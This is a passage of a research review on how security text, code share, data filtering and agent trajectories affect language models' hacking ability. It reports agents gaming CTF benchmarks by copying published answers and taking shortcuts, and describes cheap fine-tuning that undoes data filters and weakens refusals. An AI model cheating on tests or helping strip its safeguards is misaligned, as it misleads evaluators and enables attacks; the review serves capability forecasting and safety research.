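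A study of protein models, led in part by AISI, found the same trend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much with filtering as without it, but 99% as much for other proteins. The team trained only one model for each setting, so the difference between any two sizes could be partly luck, but the performance lost to filtering on viral proteins grew with every increase in size.

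This counts against the additive forecast S = a + b log C + c m, in which the data share m has the same effect at every level of compute. A better version would add a term that multiplies share and compute:

S = a + b log C + c m + d m log C

If d is positive, a researcher who estimated the effect of security text from small models would underestimate it for large ones. Including d also makes the formula harder to fit, because the researcher needs models that vary in both share and compute.

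### How much data, or which data

The share of training data on a topic would be a good predictor if removing more data reliably lowered the score more. The evidence for this is weak. Maiwald and colleagues compared two filters using models with 650 million parameters. The narrow filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training entries), and the broad one removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The broad filter removed about 42 times as many entries but increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much.

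Part of the reason is that one family of viruses, the retroviruses (which include HIV), accounted for about 77% of the damage in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The unfiltered models also performed best on this family, so their performance had the most room to fall there. When the team removed only some families, the damage stayed mostly within those families. By analogy, removing everything about one class of software flaw might greatly reduce a model's performance on that class and barely affect it on others, and a single figure for "security data" would hide the difference.

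Deep Ignorance also found that removing more documents did not consistently lower biology scores. When the pretraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone, the strict mid-training filter removed nearly twice as many documents as the filter with the classifier, but the resulting model did slightly better on multiple-choice biology questions and slightly worse on the cloze version. Most of the additional documents were probably harmless biology. The measured share of dangerous biology also depends heavily on the filter. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while the blocklist with a lenient classifier removed 0.94%. Two developers with identical data would report shares that differ ninefold if each used a different one of these filters.

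### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of their filter lasted by training the finished models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the removed material for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford likewise found token filtering ten times more robust than a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

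The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack would cost under $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount is small, but argue that finding good data could be the harder part, since the WMDP project's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is less convincing for hacking, because vulnerability reports, exploit code and solutions to security puzzles are freely available online.

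Further training on the missing viral proteins restored the protein models' performance on both tasks that Maiwald and colleagues tracked, and it took little compute at every model size. The compute needed rose from less than half an exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOP at 3 billion, but even the top figure costs less than $80. By the usual formula, the original training of the 3-billion-parameter model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so an attacker could undo the filter with roughly 0.4% of that compute. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* adds that some relevant information may survive filtering and that a simple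 probe of the model's internal values can extract it.

Recovery takes little data, which is a safety problem and another reason to count the data from every training stage. The last step of GLM-5's mid-training alone used more than 160 times as many tokens as the 305 million in these attacks.

A model can also do without stored knowledge if it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. A hacking agent usually has access to the target's code and documentation, and often to web search, so removing facts from its training data would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a model that has to answer from memory.

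### Why security data is hard to delimit

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering should succeed for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, and do less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking involves both. The details of a particular vulnerability are precise and rare, but a model can learn from ordinary software work how to read unfamiliar code, find the cause of a crash or try another approach after a failure.

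*Token inoculation* marks hazardous sentences with a special token instead of deleting them. Its developers first applied it to biology, where general encyclopedia text was enough to protect the model's harmless abilities. When they moved to security, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes adding a separate set of harmless security text, because harmless and hazardous security text are so similar that the model would otherwise refuse too much. For example, the keywords that identified practical attack material included the names of basic processor instructions and registers, which compiler engineers and operating system developers use every day.

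Software fixes are even harder to classify, because a record of a security fix shows programmers how to write safer code and attackers where the old version is weak. Removing all such records would probably make the model worse at programming, but keeping them would leave much of the exploit data in place. Chen and colleagues found that removing text about weapons left the loss on code unchanged, but weapons text overlaps with code far less than security text does.

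Even a very accurate filter misses a lot of text in a large training set. The blocklist in Deep Ignorance caught about 98% of the target documents in a test sample. If 1% of GLM-5's training data were security text and a filter caught 98% of it, 5.7 billion tokens would remain, nearly 19 times the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. A model presumably learns less per token from scattered text than from text concentrated at the end of training, but the remainder is not negligible. A stricter threshold would catch more, and Rathi and Radford found that it can compensate for a poor classifier given enough pretraining compute. In security, however, most of the additional text deleted would be ordinary code.

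Removing examples from post-training may be less effective still. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini models acquire from fine-tuning examples. For two of the behaviours, deleting certain small sets of prompts did not reduce the behaviour, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts did. The behaviour apparently came from the model that had written the original responses, and was present in other examples too. If a model that is good at hacking wrote a developer's agent trajectories, deleting the ones about security might leave some of that model's working habits in the rest, although nobody appears to have tested this.

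### What exists for cybersecurity

Deep Ignorance did not test the idea for hacking. It even used offensive security documents from the WMDP project as examples of text that the classifier should keep. Chen and colleagues tested the idea for weapons, and Rathi and Radford tested it for medicine.

The closest experiment is by Roland and colleagues, who withheld cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The security data was research papers totalling about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the 16 billion tokens used to train their main model, which had 800 million parameters. They measured the fraction of the baseline's compute that would have been enough to reach the filtered model's loss, which is the inverse of the slowdown. When only half of the training data had labels, and the filter therefore missed much of the material, the filtered models averaged 0.85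 on the withheld subjects, equivalent to losing just 15% of the compute. Security data might well resemble this half-labelled case because its boundaries are blurred.

The training set still contained general code from public repositories, probably including security tools and fixes. The team also measured only loss, and a model that poorly predicts research papers about attacks might still be able to carry out an attack. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that cleanly separating a dangerous ability from a useful one may be impossible when the two overlap heavily.

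No known published experiment removes security data from otherwise equal models at scale and then tests them as hacking agents, although Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reports removing cyberattack material from one of its own models. Cost is probably one reason. Deep Ignorance pretrained its models under a computing contract worth $476,000, but by the standard formula each model used only about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one three-hundredth of the estimate for GLM-5. Models that small would almost certainly fail every difficult hacking task with or without security data, so testing them on those tasks would not show the effect of removing it.

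Removing security text before training could settle part of the disagreement over where hacking ability comes from. If AISI is right that this ability is largely a by-product of programming skill and autonomy, the removal should lower scores on WMDP-Cyber towards chance but barely change results on simulated networks. If hacking ability is limited mainly by specialist knowledge, both should fall. Removing the same amount of general code from another model's training data would show which removal reduces performance more.

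### From a removal to a forecast

A removal experiment compares the score of a model trained on data with the usual share of some kind of text to the score of a model trained with none of it. In Deep Ignorance, those scores were about 43% and 35% on multiple-choice biology questions. The difference is good evidence that the removed text caused part of the score, for models of that size on that test. But it does not show what would happen if a developer doubled the share. The score might rise by another eight points to 51%, or stay at 43% because the model had already learned all it could from that kind of text.

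A 7,000-fold slowdown shows how wrong a forecast based only on compute can be in the extreme case where a developer has thoroughly filtered out a subject. But most developers probably train on some security text, so the practical question is whether a 2% share makes a model noticeably better at hacking than a 0.5% share. None of these experiments varied the share within that range.

Testing four shares, say 0%, 0.25%, 1% and 4%, at two levels of compute would be enough for a first estimate of the curve and how it changes with scale. Each Deep Ignorance model took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, so eight runs of that size would cost around $500,000 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The models would still be too weak for tests on simulated networks, but differences between them could show up on easier tests, such as security questions, puzzles with part of the solution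 supplied, or the lowest tiers of ExploitBench.

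## Experiments that add code and security text

Developers usually want to make a model better at something, so experiments that add data are more common than experiments that remove it. Some teams have varied the share of general code in pretraining. Others have trained finished models further on security text. The code experiments have better controls, but the security experiments bear more directly on hacking ability.

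### The share of general code

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (2025, first posted in 2024) is an early controlled study of the share of code in training data, from the AI company Cohere. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained six models from scratch on data with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% code, with ordinary text making up the rest. Each model had 470 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, so all six used the same compute, about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each.

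Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% better than with no code (all changes in this experiment are relative). It stayed fairly steady up to 75% code and then fell quickly, and the all-code model did 18.3% worse than the model without code. World knowledge declined as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. Only the scores for writing short Python programs kept rising up to 100% code.

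Aryabumi and colleagues call that last rise linear, but the first portion of code seems to have helped the most. The model trained without code scored zero, and the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the model trained on 25% code. The first 25% of code therefore produced 38% of the top score, whereas a linear rise from zero would have produced 25%. The best share of code for hacking is presumably below 100%, because hacking draws on reasoning and knowledge as well as programming, but the experiment included no security test.

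The type of code also mattered. In a model trained only on code, replacing 10% of the web code with formally verified synthetic Python problems raised coding scores by 44.9%. Replacing 15% with notebooks, forum threads and bug reports lowered scores by 9.4%. The coding tests were in Python, which favoured the model trained on the synthetic problems.

The timing of the code data also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues gave one model a final training stage of 40 billion tokens, 20% of them code, and its coding scores rose by 20%. The same stage without code produced no gain in coding. The 8 billion tokens of code were less than 2% of the model's total training data.

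More recently, the CAMEL study found that the best share of code in the training data falls as models grow. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests why a small model trained on 65% code produces tool calls more readily than one trained on prose. An agent acts by writing structured commands full of braces, colons and quotation marks, which are common in code and rare in prose. Code also contains billions of examples of correctly matched brackets. This advantage probably matters less for large models, which train on plenty of code anyway.

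*Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested whether skill at software engineering carries over to hacking. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to fix software issues solved none of the hacking tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored lower on every benchmark than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size.

That is only weak evidence against AISI's view that hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming and autonomy. AISI was describing much larger models with far broader training. The software models started from a coding version of Qwen2.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training. Narrow fine-tuning can also tie a model to one set of tools. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a study in which agents trained on recorded sessions performed much worse after small changes to the interface.

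### Models trained further on security text

Three teams have published enough detail about their security models to allow a comparison. All three models have 8 billion parameters.

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe Foundation-Sec-8B, a model built at Cisco. They crawled 4 tebibytes of web content, filtered it down to 5.1 billion tokens and trained Llama 3.1-8B on those tokens. They avoided ready-made web collections partly because a standard language filter mistakes vulnerability descriptions, which contain codes and fragments, for non-English text.

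In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 191 million tokens from selected sources, about half of them vulnerability descriptions, and 2.57 billion tokens filtered from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. They made two passes over this material.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) used the largest corpus of the three. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 11.7 billion tokens of web text, including some general educational pages to limit forgetting, then added about 0.85 billion tokens from selected sources, such as hacking tutorials, tool manuals and solutions to practice attacks.

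The table gives each model's score before and after this training. In flaw classification, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it. The other two tests are multiple-choice. One covers threat intelligence (knowledge of attackers and their methods), and the other, CyberMetric, covers security in general. The teams used different prompts, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

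| Model | Added tokens | Flaw classification | Threat intelligence | CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 63.0% → 72.0% | 62.3% → 66.2% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| Llama-Primus-Base | 2.8 billion, twice | 59.1% → 67.8% | 64.2% → 66.8% | 85.6% → 86.6% |
| RedSage-8B-Base | 12.5 billion | 63.5% → 78.4% | 68.8% → 71.0% | 92.0% → 92.6% |

Flaw classification improved by 9 to 15 points, and the other two tests by less than 4. The headline figures don't show this difference. Yu and colleagues report a 15.88% improvement in the sum of seven scores, one of which is an error that they subtract. About half of the improvement came from a decline in that error, which measures how badly the model predicts the severity of vulnerabilities. The five accuracy scores in the sum rose by an average of 2.8 points. RedSage gained 3.75 points on average across nine tests, and 80% of that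 came from flaw classification and one other test.

Foundation-Sec-8B also allows a rough comparison between the effects of training data and model size, because Kassianik and colleagues tested it against Llama 3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. After training on five billion tokens of security text, the smaller model scored slightly higher on flaw classification (72.0% against 70.9%). On threat intelligence, it closed about 70% of the gap between Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B. The training did not narrow the gap on two other tests. The model was 7 points behind Llama 3.1-70B on CyberMetric, and its score on SecBench, another set of security questions, fell slightly, leaving it 11 points behind.

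The choice of base model mattered at least as much. When Suryanto and colleagues ran the older models on their nine tests, Foundation-Sec-8B averaged 1.5 points higher than Llama 3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model of the same size, averaged 3.9 points higher than Foundation-Sec-8B.

### Other explanations for the gains

Extra compute, the simplest alternative explanation, is unlikely to account for the gain. Qwen3-8B-Base had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, so RedSage's 12.5 billion added about 0.035% to its compute. A forecast based on total compute would predict no visible change. However, text at the end of training can have an outsized effect, and some of the gain might have appeared with any clean, factual text.

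A control trained on an equal amount of other text would settle this. The code-share study had one, but none of the three security-text papers appears to. Yu and colleagues compared two sets of security text, each 0.23 billion tokens, one with duplicates removed and one without. The model trained on the deduplicated set did much better, which shows that removing duplicates helps but doesn't test whether security text helps more than other text.

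RedSage offers a partial check on whether the gains come from the amount of extra training. Training on the 11.7 billion tokens of web text alone raised the nine-test average by 1.9 points, while training on 0.15 billion tokens of selected sources raised it by 3.6. The amount of extra training therefore cannot be the main cause. This is a problem for forecasts based on data shares, because the smaller corpus produced nearly twice the gain with about one-eightieth of the tokens.

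A small corpus can also seem more effective than it is when the base model is already strong. Mayoral-Vilches cites a model that started from Llama-3.3-70B, trained on only 126 million more words, and outscored specialised models trained on about 20 times as much. It scored 93.3% on CyberMetric, but Kassianik and colleagues measured 91.8% for Llama-3.3-70B's predecessor without any added security text.

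Some test questions also closely resemble the training material. In flaw classification, the model must link entries in two public catalogues, one of individual vulnerabilities and one of weakness types. Security corpora draw heavily on such catalogues, so part of the large gain on this test may be recall. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) has the same problem. It fine-tuned seven models on 54,928 security instructions and answers, and they reached up to 92.5% on CyberMetric. The training data came partly from government standards and research papers, which are also among the sources of CyberMetric's questions.

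ElZemity and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of every model they tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting malicious instructions fell from 0.95 to 0.15. A model that refuses less could score higher on a hacking test without having learned anything new.

All of the base models had already been trained on some security text. Suryanto and colleagues' classifier flagged 89.8 billion of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens (0.6%) as possible security text. Yu and colleagues' classifier found 15.3 billion tokens in FineWeb at a lenient threshold (about 0.1%) and 1.2 billion at a strict one (about 0.008%). If only 0.1% of Qwen3's training data was security text, the model had already been trained on 36 billion tokens of it, nearly three times as many as RedSage added. These experiments therefore measure the value of adding more security text late in training, which could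 be small even if the original security text was essential.

### From knowledge to hands-on skill

None of the three teams reports testing its model on hacking tasks. Suryanto and colleagues left capture-the-flag tasks out of their benchmark comparison because those tasks are interactive. It is therefore unknown whether a 9-point gain in flaw classification makes a model any better at breaking into a system, and evidence on that question has to come from other models.

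*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,084 published solutions to security puzzles into 3,992 questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), GPT-4o got 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions right but solved only 19.5% of actual puzzles. These percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions but not on puzzles. The open-ended questions are more informative. They covered the same techniques, but the models often failed to choose the right one for the situation.

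A model's knowledge score can predict its hacking score even when the gap between the two is large, but only if models with more knowledge also score higher on hacking. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report both scores for four models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes the two alias models.

| Model | CyberMetric (knowledge) | SecEval (knowledge) | Cybench (hands-on) |
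|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

Alias1 and Qwen3-32B scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but alias1 solved three times as many Cybench tasks. Alias0, which had the best SecEval score, solved fewer than half as many as alias1. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and knowledge and skill probably rise together between very weak and very strong models. But among capable models, knowledge scores are too close to the maximum to predict much. GPT-4o scored about 88% on Ji and colleagues' multiple-choice questions long before any model could complete one of AISI's ranges.

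Models seem to benefit from security text that they receive while working on a problem. Ji and colleagues built an agent that looks up relevant techniques as it works, and it solved 73 of 100 puzzles, compared with 39 for the original system. They also gave it better tools, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the text alone. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) concludes from several benchmarks that adding agent tools changes results more than moving to the next generation of models does.

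Hands-on scores are flawed too, because they count successes that came from shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how six models obtained the hidden strings and found that on Cybench, a median of only 62% of the successes were genuine. That much noise could easily hide a modest benefit from security text.

### The debate over publishing offensive research

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish attack techniques and tools. Critics think publication makes attacks easier. Supporters reply that security teams need the same tools and that capable attackers would find the techniques anyway.

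In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack simulation team, argues that any public blog post, code repository or conference talk can end up in a training set. The article offers no measurements, but he thinks models are shortening the time defenders have to respond to a published technique, because using one no longer takes as much skill and practice. Fussell expects introductory material to stay public while the most advanced work moves to private groups. He notes that some speakers already describe a technique without releasing the full code.

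The first part of this argument, that models absorb published solutions, fits the evidence. The models that Ji and colleagues tested could answer most multiple-choice questions drawn from such solutions. Much less evidence supports the idea that training on more of them makes a model a better attacker. RedSage's selected sources included about 38 million tokens of attack tutorials, worked solutions and example attack inputs, and its developers wrote their questions on offensive skills from those same documents. Even with that advantage, the score on those questions rose only from 88.2% to 88.7%. After fine-tuning on conversations made from the selected sources, RedSage scored 2.9 points higher than the standard Qwen3-8B, also on multiple-choice questions.

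The best hands-on evidence comes from *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of puzzles from past competitions, many with solutions online, but only 6.3% of puzzles in live competitions. The live puzzles may have been harder, so Lee and colleagues reran the old puzzles with an instruction not to use remembered information. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This suggests some recall, although the difference could partly be luck, and the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate reasoning.

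Web search had a larger effect, raising one agent's success rate on the old puzzles from 12.6% to 24.1%. Lee and colleagues found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the answer directly, and in the other 8 it followed a published solution.

Published research thus seems to help a model most with the exact problem it describes. On a puzzle, that help amounts to cheating, but it could matter in real attacks because thousands of unpatched machines can share the flaw described in a single article.

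Published solutions can also be used to generate simulated records of agents at work. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the Cyber-Zero team did this, and that training on the records raised scores on hands-on hacking benchmarks by 13.1 percentage points. Training on such records may help a model far more than training on the text of the solutions.

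## Experiments that add agent trajectories and practice tasks

An agent trajectory includes the failed commands, misread errors and abandoned ideas that published solutions to security puzzles usually leave out. Each step records the agent's reasoning, its command and the resulting output, so a model trained on trajectories practises choosing a sensible next action after bad results as well as good ones.

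Developers add practice to training through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates recorded trajectories, usually successful attempts by a stronger model.

### A few hundred trajectories

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could improve from training on a very small set of trajectories. CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 capture-the-flag challenges that run on isolated practice machines. Two large open models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, attempted the challenges. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, which left 486 trajectories from 274 challenges. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on these trajectories and tested them on 323 other challenges from InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level)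 and Cybench.

*Cyber-Zero* used the same base models and tests but trained the models on 9,464 simulated trajectories, in which one model played the puzzle-solver and another imitated the computer's replies.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 trajectories) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
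| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest average gain among the Qwen3 models in *Cyber-Zero* is 11.4 points, somewhat less than the 13.1 that Mayoral-Vilches cites.

Before training on the Cyber-Zero trajectories, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model. The training raised the smaller model's score by 9.9 points, putting it ahead of the larger model without it. If both models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, the trajectories improved the score about as much as a fourfold increase in pretraining compute.

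The gains look less impressive as counts of solved puzzles. Training with CTF-Dojo raised the 32-billion-parameter model's total from about 71 to 103, and half of the 32 additional puzzles were high-school puzzles. On Cybench, the rise from 5% to 17.5% was an increase from two puzzles to seven. Zhuo and colleagues removed puzzles that appear in the tests, but CTF-Dojo still contains others from some of the same competitions, which may have raised the scores slightly.

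The trained 32-billion-parameter model also scored higher than both models that had produced its training data (30.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 24.5% for Qwen3-Coder). The two larger models failed often, but the training set contained only their successes, which may explain the result.

### How small an influential share can be

The CTF-Dojo team used only trajectories of up to 32,768 tokens, so the whole set holds at most

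486 × 32,768 ≈ 15.9 million tokens.

Qwen3-8B-Base had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. The trajectories' share is therefore at most

(15.9 × 10⁶) / (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 0.00004%, less than one token in two million. The model went through the set twice, which added less than a millionth to its training compute. RedSage, the security model described earlier, had almost 800 times as many tokens of added text.

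A forecast based on total compute and most declarations of a data mix would completely miss the effect of these trajectories. The Cyber-Zero set is larger, at up to 310 million tokens, but a developer who rounded shares to the nearest hundredth of a percent would still report both sets as 0.00%.

The token count also doesn't reflect the effort needed to produce the data. The two larger models made a combined twelve attempts at each challenge, and many challenges had only one success. The number of distinct tasks, and whether a real system confirmed each success, would describe such a dataset better than its share of tokens.

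### Score against amount of data

Zhuo and colleagues also trained on smaller parts of CTF-Dojo. They describe the 32-billion-parameter model's rise from 22.0% to 31.9% as nearly linear in the number of trajectories. The 14-billion-parameter model did not benefit from the first 100 trajectories, scoring 19.8% with them and 20.1% without, a difference of one puzzle.

The gain cannot keep growing linearly, because at the same rate 9,464 trajectories would add 193 percentage points. The 9,464 trajectories in Cyber-Zero added 11.4. The two sets contain different kinds of trajectories, so they are not points on one curve, but the comparison shows that the number of trajectories alone is a poor guide to the gain.

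Trajectory quality probably explains part of the difference. When Cyber-Zero trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only a tenth of its challenges, which would be roughly 950 trajectories, the model scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its 60.4% before training. CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories raised the same model to 71.4%. Those trajectories came from real practice machines, whereas Cyber-Zero's came from simulated ones, which can return output that a real machine never would.

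*Cyber-Zero* reports two further experiments that varied the training data. Training on all of the challenges instead of a tenth of them raised the 14-billion-parameter model's InterCode-CTF score from 58.2% to 73.6%. Training on three trajectories per challenge instead of one raised its NYU CTF Bench score from 5.7% to 9.9%, or from about 11 puzzles to 19. Both changes also increased the total amount of data, so neither experiment isolates the effect of variety. A cleaner test would compare, for example, 3,000 challenges with one trajectory each against 1,000 challenges with three each.

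The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero experiments cannot show whether larger models benefit more from added data, because they cover only a fourfold range of model sizes and use small tests. The CTF-Dojo results seem consistent with the removal experiments, where the effect of data grew with model size, since the largest model gained most. But the Cyber-Zero gains were nearly equal across the three Qwen3 sizes, and among the older Qwen2.5 models the middle size gained most.

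Mayoral-Vilches describes a much larger collection, CAI Dataset, which holds 230,935 session logs, about 475 times as many records as CTF-Dojo. Users of an open-source security agent generated the logs over fourteen months. Unlike the two puzzle sets, the dataset includes failed attempts and work on real systems. An automatic classification found that 36.4% of the prompts concern offence and 27.5% concern business or integration work, so counting all of the data as hacking practice would overstate the amount. The dataset comes in several sizes, which would suit an experiment on how far the curve keeps rising with more data.

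### A larger model and a harder test

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a much larger model, Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters (17 billion active). The model was fine-tuned on trajectories of reproducing and repairing known vulnerabilities, together with security questions and answers. Its score on CyberGym, with one hour per task, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. With the same tools and time limit, Kimi K2.7 scored 51.7% and GLM 5.2 scored 43.3%, although both have about twice as many active parameters as Qwen 3.5.

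This gain is much larger than the average gains of the Qwen3 models, and it came on real software. However, many of the training tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public bug-finding programme, which also supplied the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. The training therefore closely resembled the test, so the result does not show that the model improved at other kinds of attack. The score also depended on how the agent shortened its history. The trained model scored 45.6% when the agent cut off old material and 58.1% when the agent summarised it.

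### Practice through reinforcement learning

OpenAI obtained a very different result when it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with a large computing budget could make gpt-oss-120b, before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a terminal and a web browser. The company held back the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated networks.

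The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. Neither the trained model nor OpenAI's stronger o3 completed any of the networks without hints. The team also tried fine-tuning on successful trajectories from a precursor of o3, and letting the model choose the best of several actions at each step, but neither added more than four points. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even after this training, the model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical".

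CTF-Dojo used almost the same number of challenges (274) and raised a much smaller model's score by ten points. The difference is probably due in part to gpt-oss's earlier training, which had already included extensive reinforcement learning on general agent tasks. Most of its remaining failures were general agent errors, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. Gpt-oss also never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score, whereas in biology this accounted for part of its improvement.

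The tests also differed. Half of the extra puzzles that the CTF-Dojo model solved were at high-school level, while Wallace and colleagues used puzzles of that level for training. They describe their dataset as fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their result is good evidence that a few hundred more puzzles add little to a model that already has plenty of agent training, but weaker evidence that a large and varied set would add little.

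The same study includes a rare comparison of two non-zero shares of biology data in pretraining. Gpt-oss had about half as much biology-related pretraining data as OpenAI's o4-mini. The two models performed similarly on general tests and, after the same training not to refuse requests, on biology tests. Halving the share apparently had little effect on biology performance, although other differences between the models may have hidden a larger effect.

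Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains on narrow skills. Mayoral-Vilches cites a project that trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 automatically generated cryptography tasks. Given eight attempts at each cryptography puzzle, the model went from solving 35% of them at least once to solving 88%. Another project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain higher privileges on Linux machines, first on 1,000 recorded attempts and then through reinforcement learning. The model succeeded 95.8% of the time on twelve held-out scenarios, within 1.7 points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Training compute would predict that score very poorly, though it might still predict how the two models compare on a long attack that needs many different skills.

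Developers now mix security tasks with other training tasks, which makes the effect of the security tasks harder to isolate. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a single run of reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and the reproduction of known vulnerabilities. Scores rose in all four areas during the run, including on the company's own cyber test. The cyber tasks probably helped raise the cyber score, but the coding tasks may have too. Repeating the run without the cyber tasks would separate the two effects. The original run cost $0.9 million for the smaller of Xiaomi's two models.

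These runs are also far larger than the trajectory sets. One step of Xiaomi's training used at least 2.7 billion tokens, more than eight times the maximum size of the entire Cyber-Zero set.

### Does ordinary software practice transfer?

If AISI is right that hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming and autonomy, practice on ordinary software tasks should raise cyber scores. In Cyber-Zero's tests, software models initially did worse than general models, but further training showed that those first scores were partly misleading. The smaller software model began at 0% because it often failed to follow the instructions. After training on the Cyber-Zero trajectories, it solved 16.7% of the puzzles, compared with 16.8% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size with the same training. The larger software model reached 26.3%, and its ordinary counterpart reached 27.9%.

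So the software practice did no serious lasting damage, but it gave no advantage either. If it had built skills useful for hacking, the software models should have finished ahead.

More recent evidence fits AISI's view better. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six tests. Its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that includes some in security, and from 1.4% to 12.1% on the harder Terminal-Bench 3, which also includes security tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen work for Surge AI, which supplies this kind of training data.

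These averages combine security with several other subjects, so the security tasks may have improved more than the rest or hardly at all. On a test of adding features to software, the median failed attempt by the original model already passed 86% of the required checks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and improved by learning to finish work better, such as by checking every requirement and testing its own assumptions. An attempt at a long attack also fails if it falls just short.

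The training method may explain why the two studies disagree. The software models in Cyber-Zero learned by imitating recorded trajectories. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which models trained by imitation tended to memorise, while those trained by reinforcement learning could handle new variants of a task. Their model is also more than thirty times as large as the ones in Cyber-Zero. A direct test would train one model on ordinary software tasks and report its scores on hacking tests alone.

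### New skill, or skill already there?

A few hundred trajectories could raise a model's score by teaching it new techniques. Or they could bring out ability the model already had from pretraining, by showing it how to use its tools, when to check its work and how long to keep trying.

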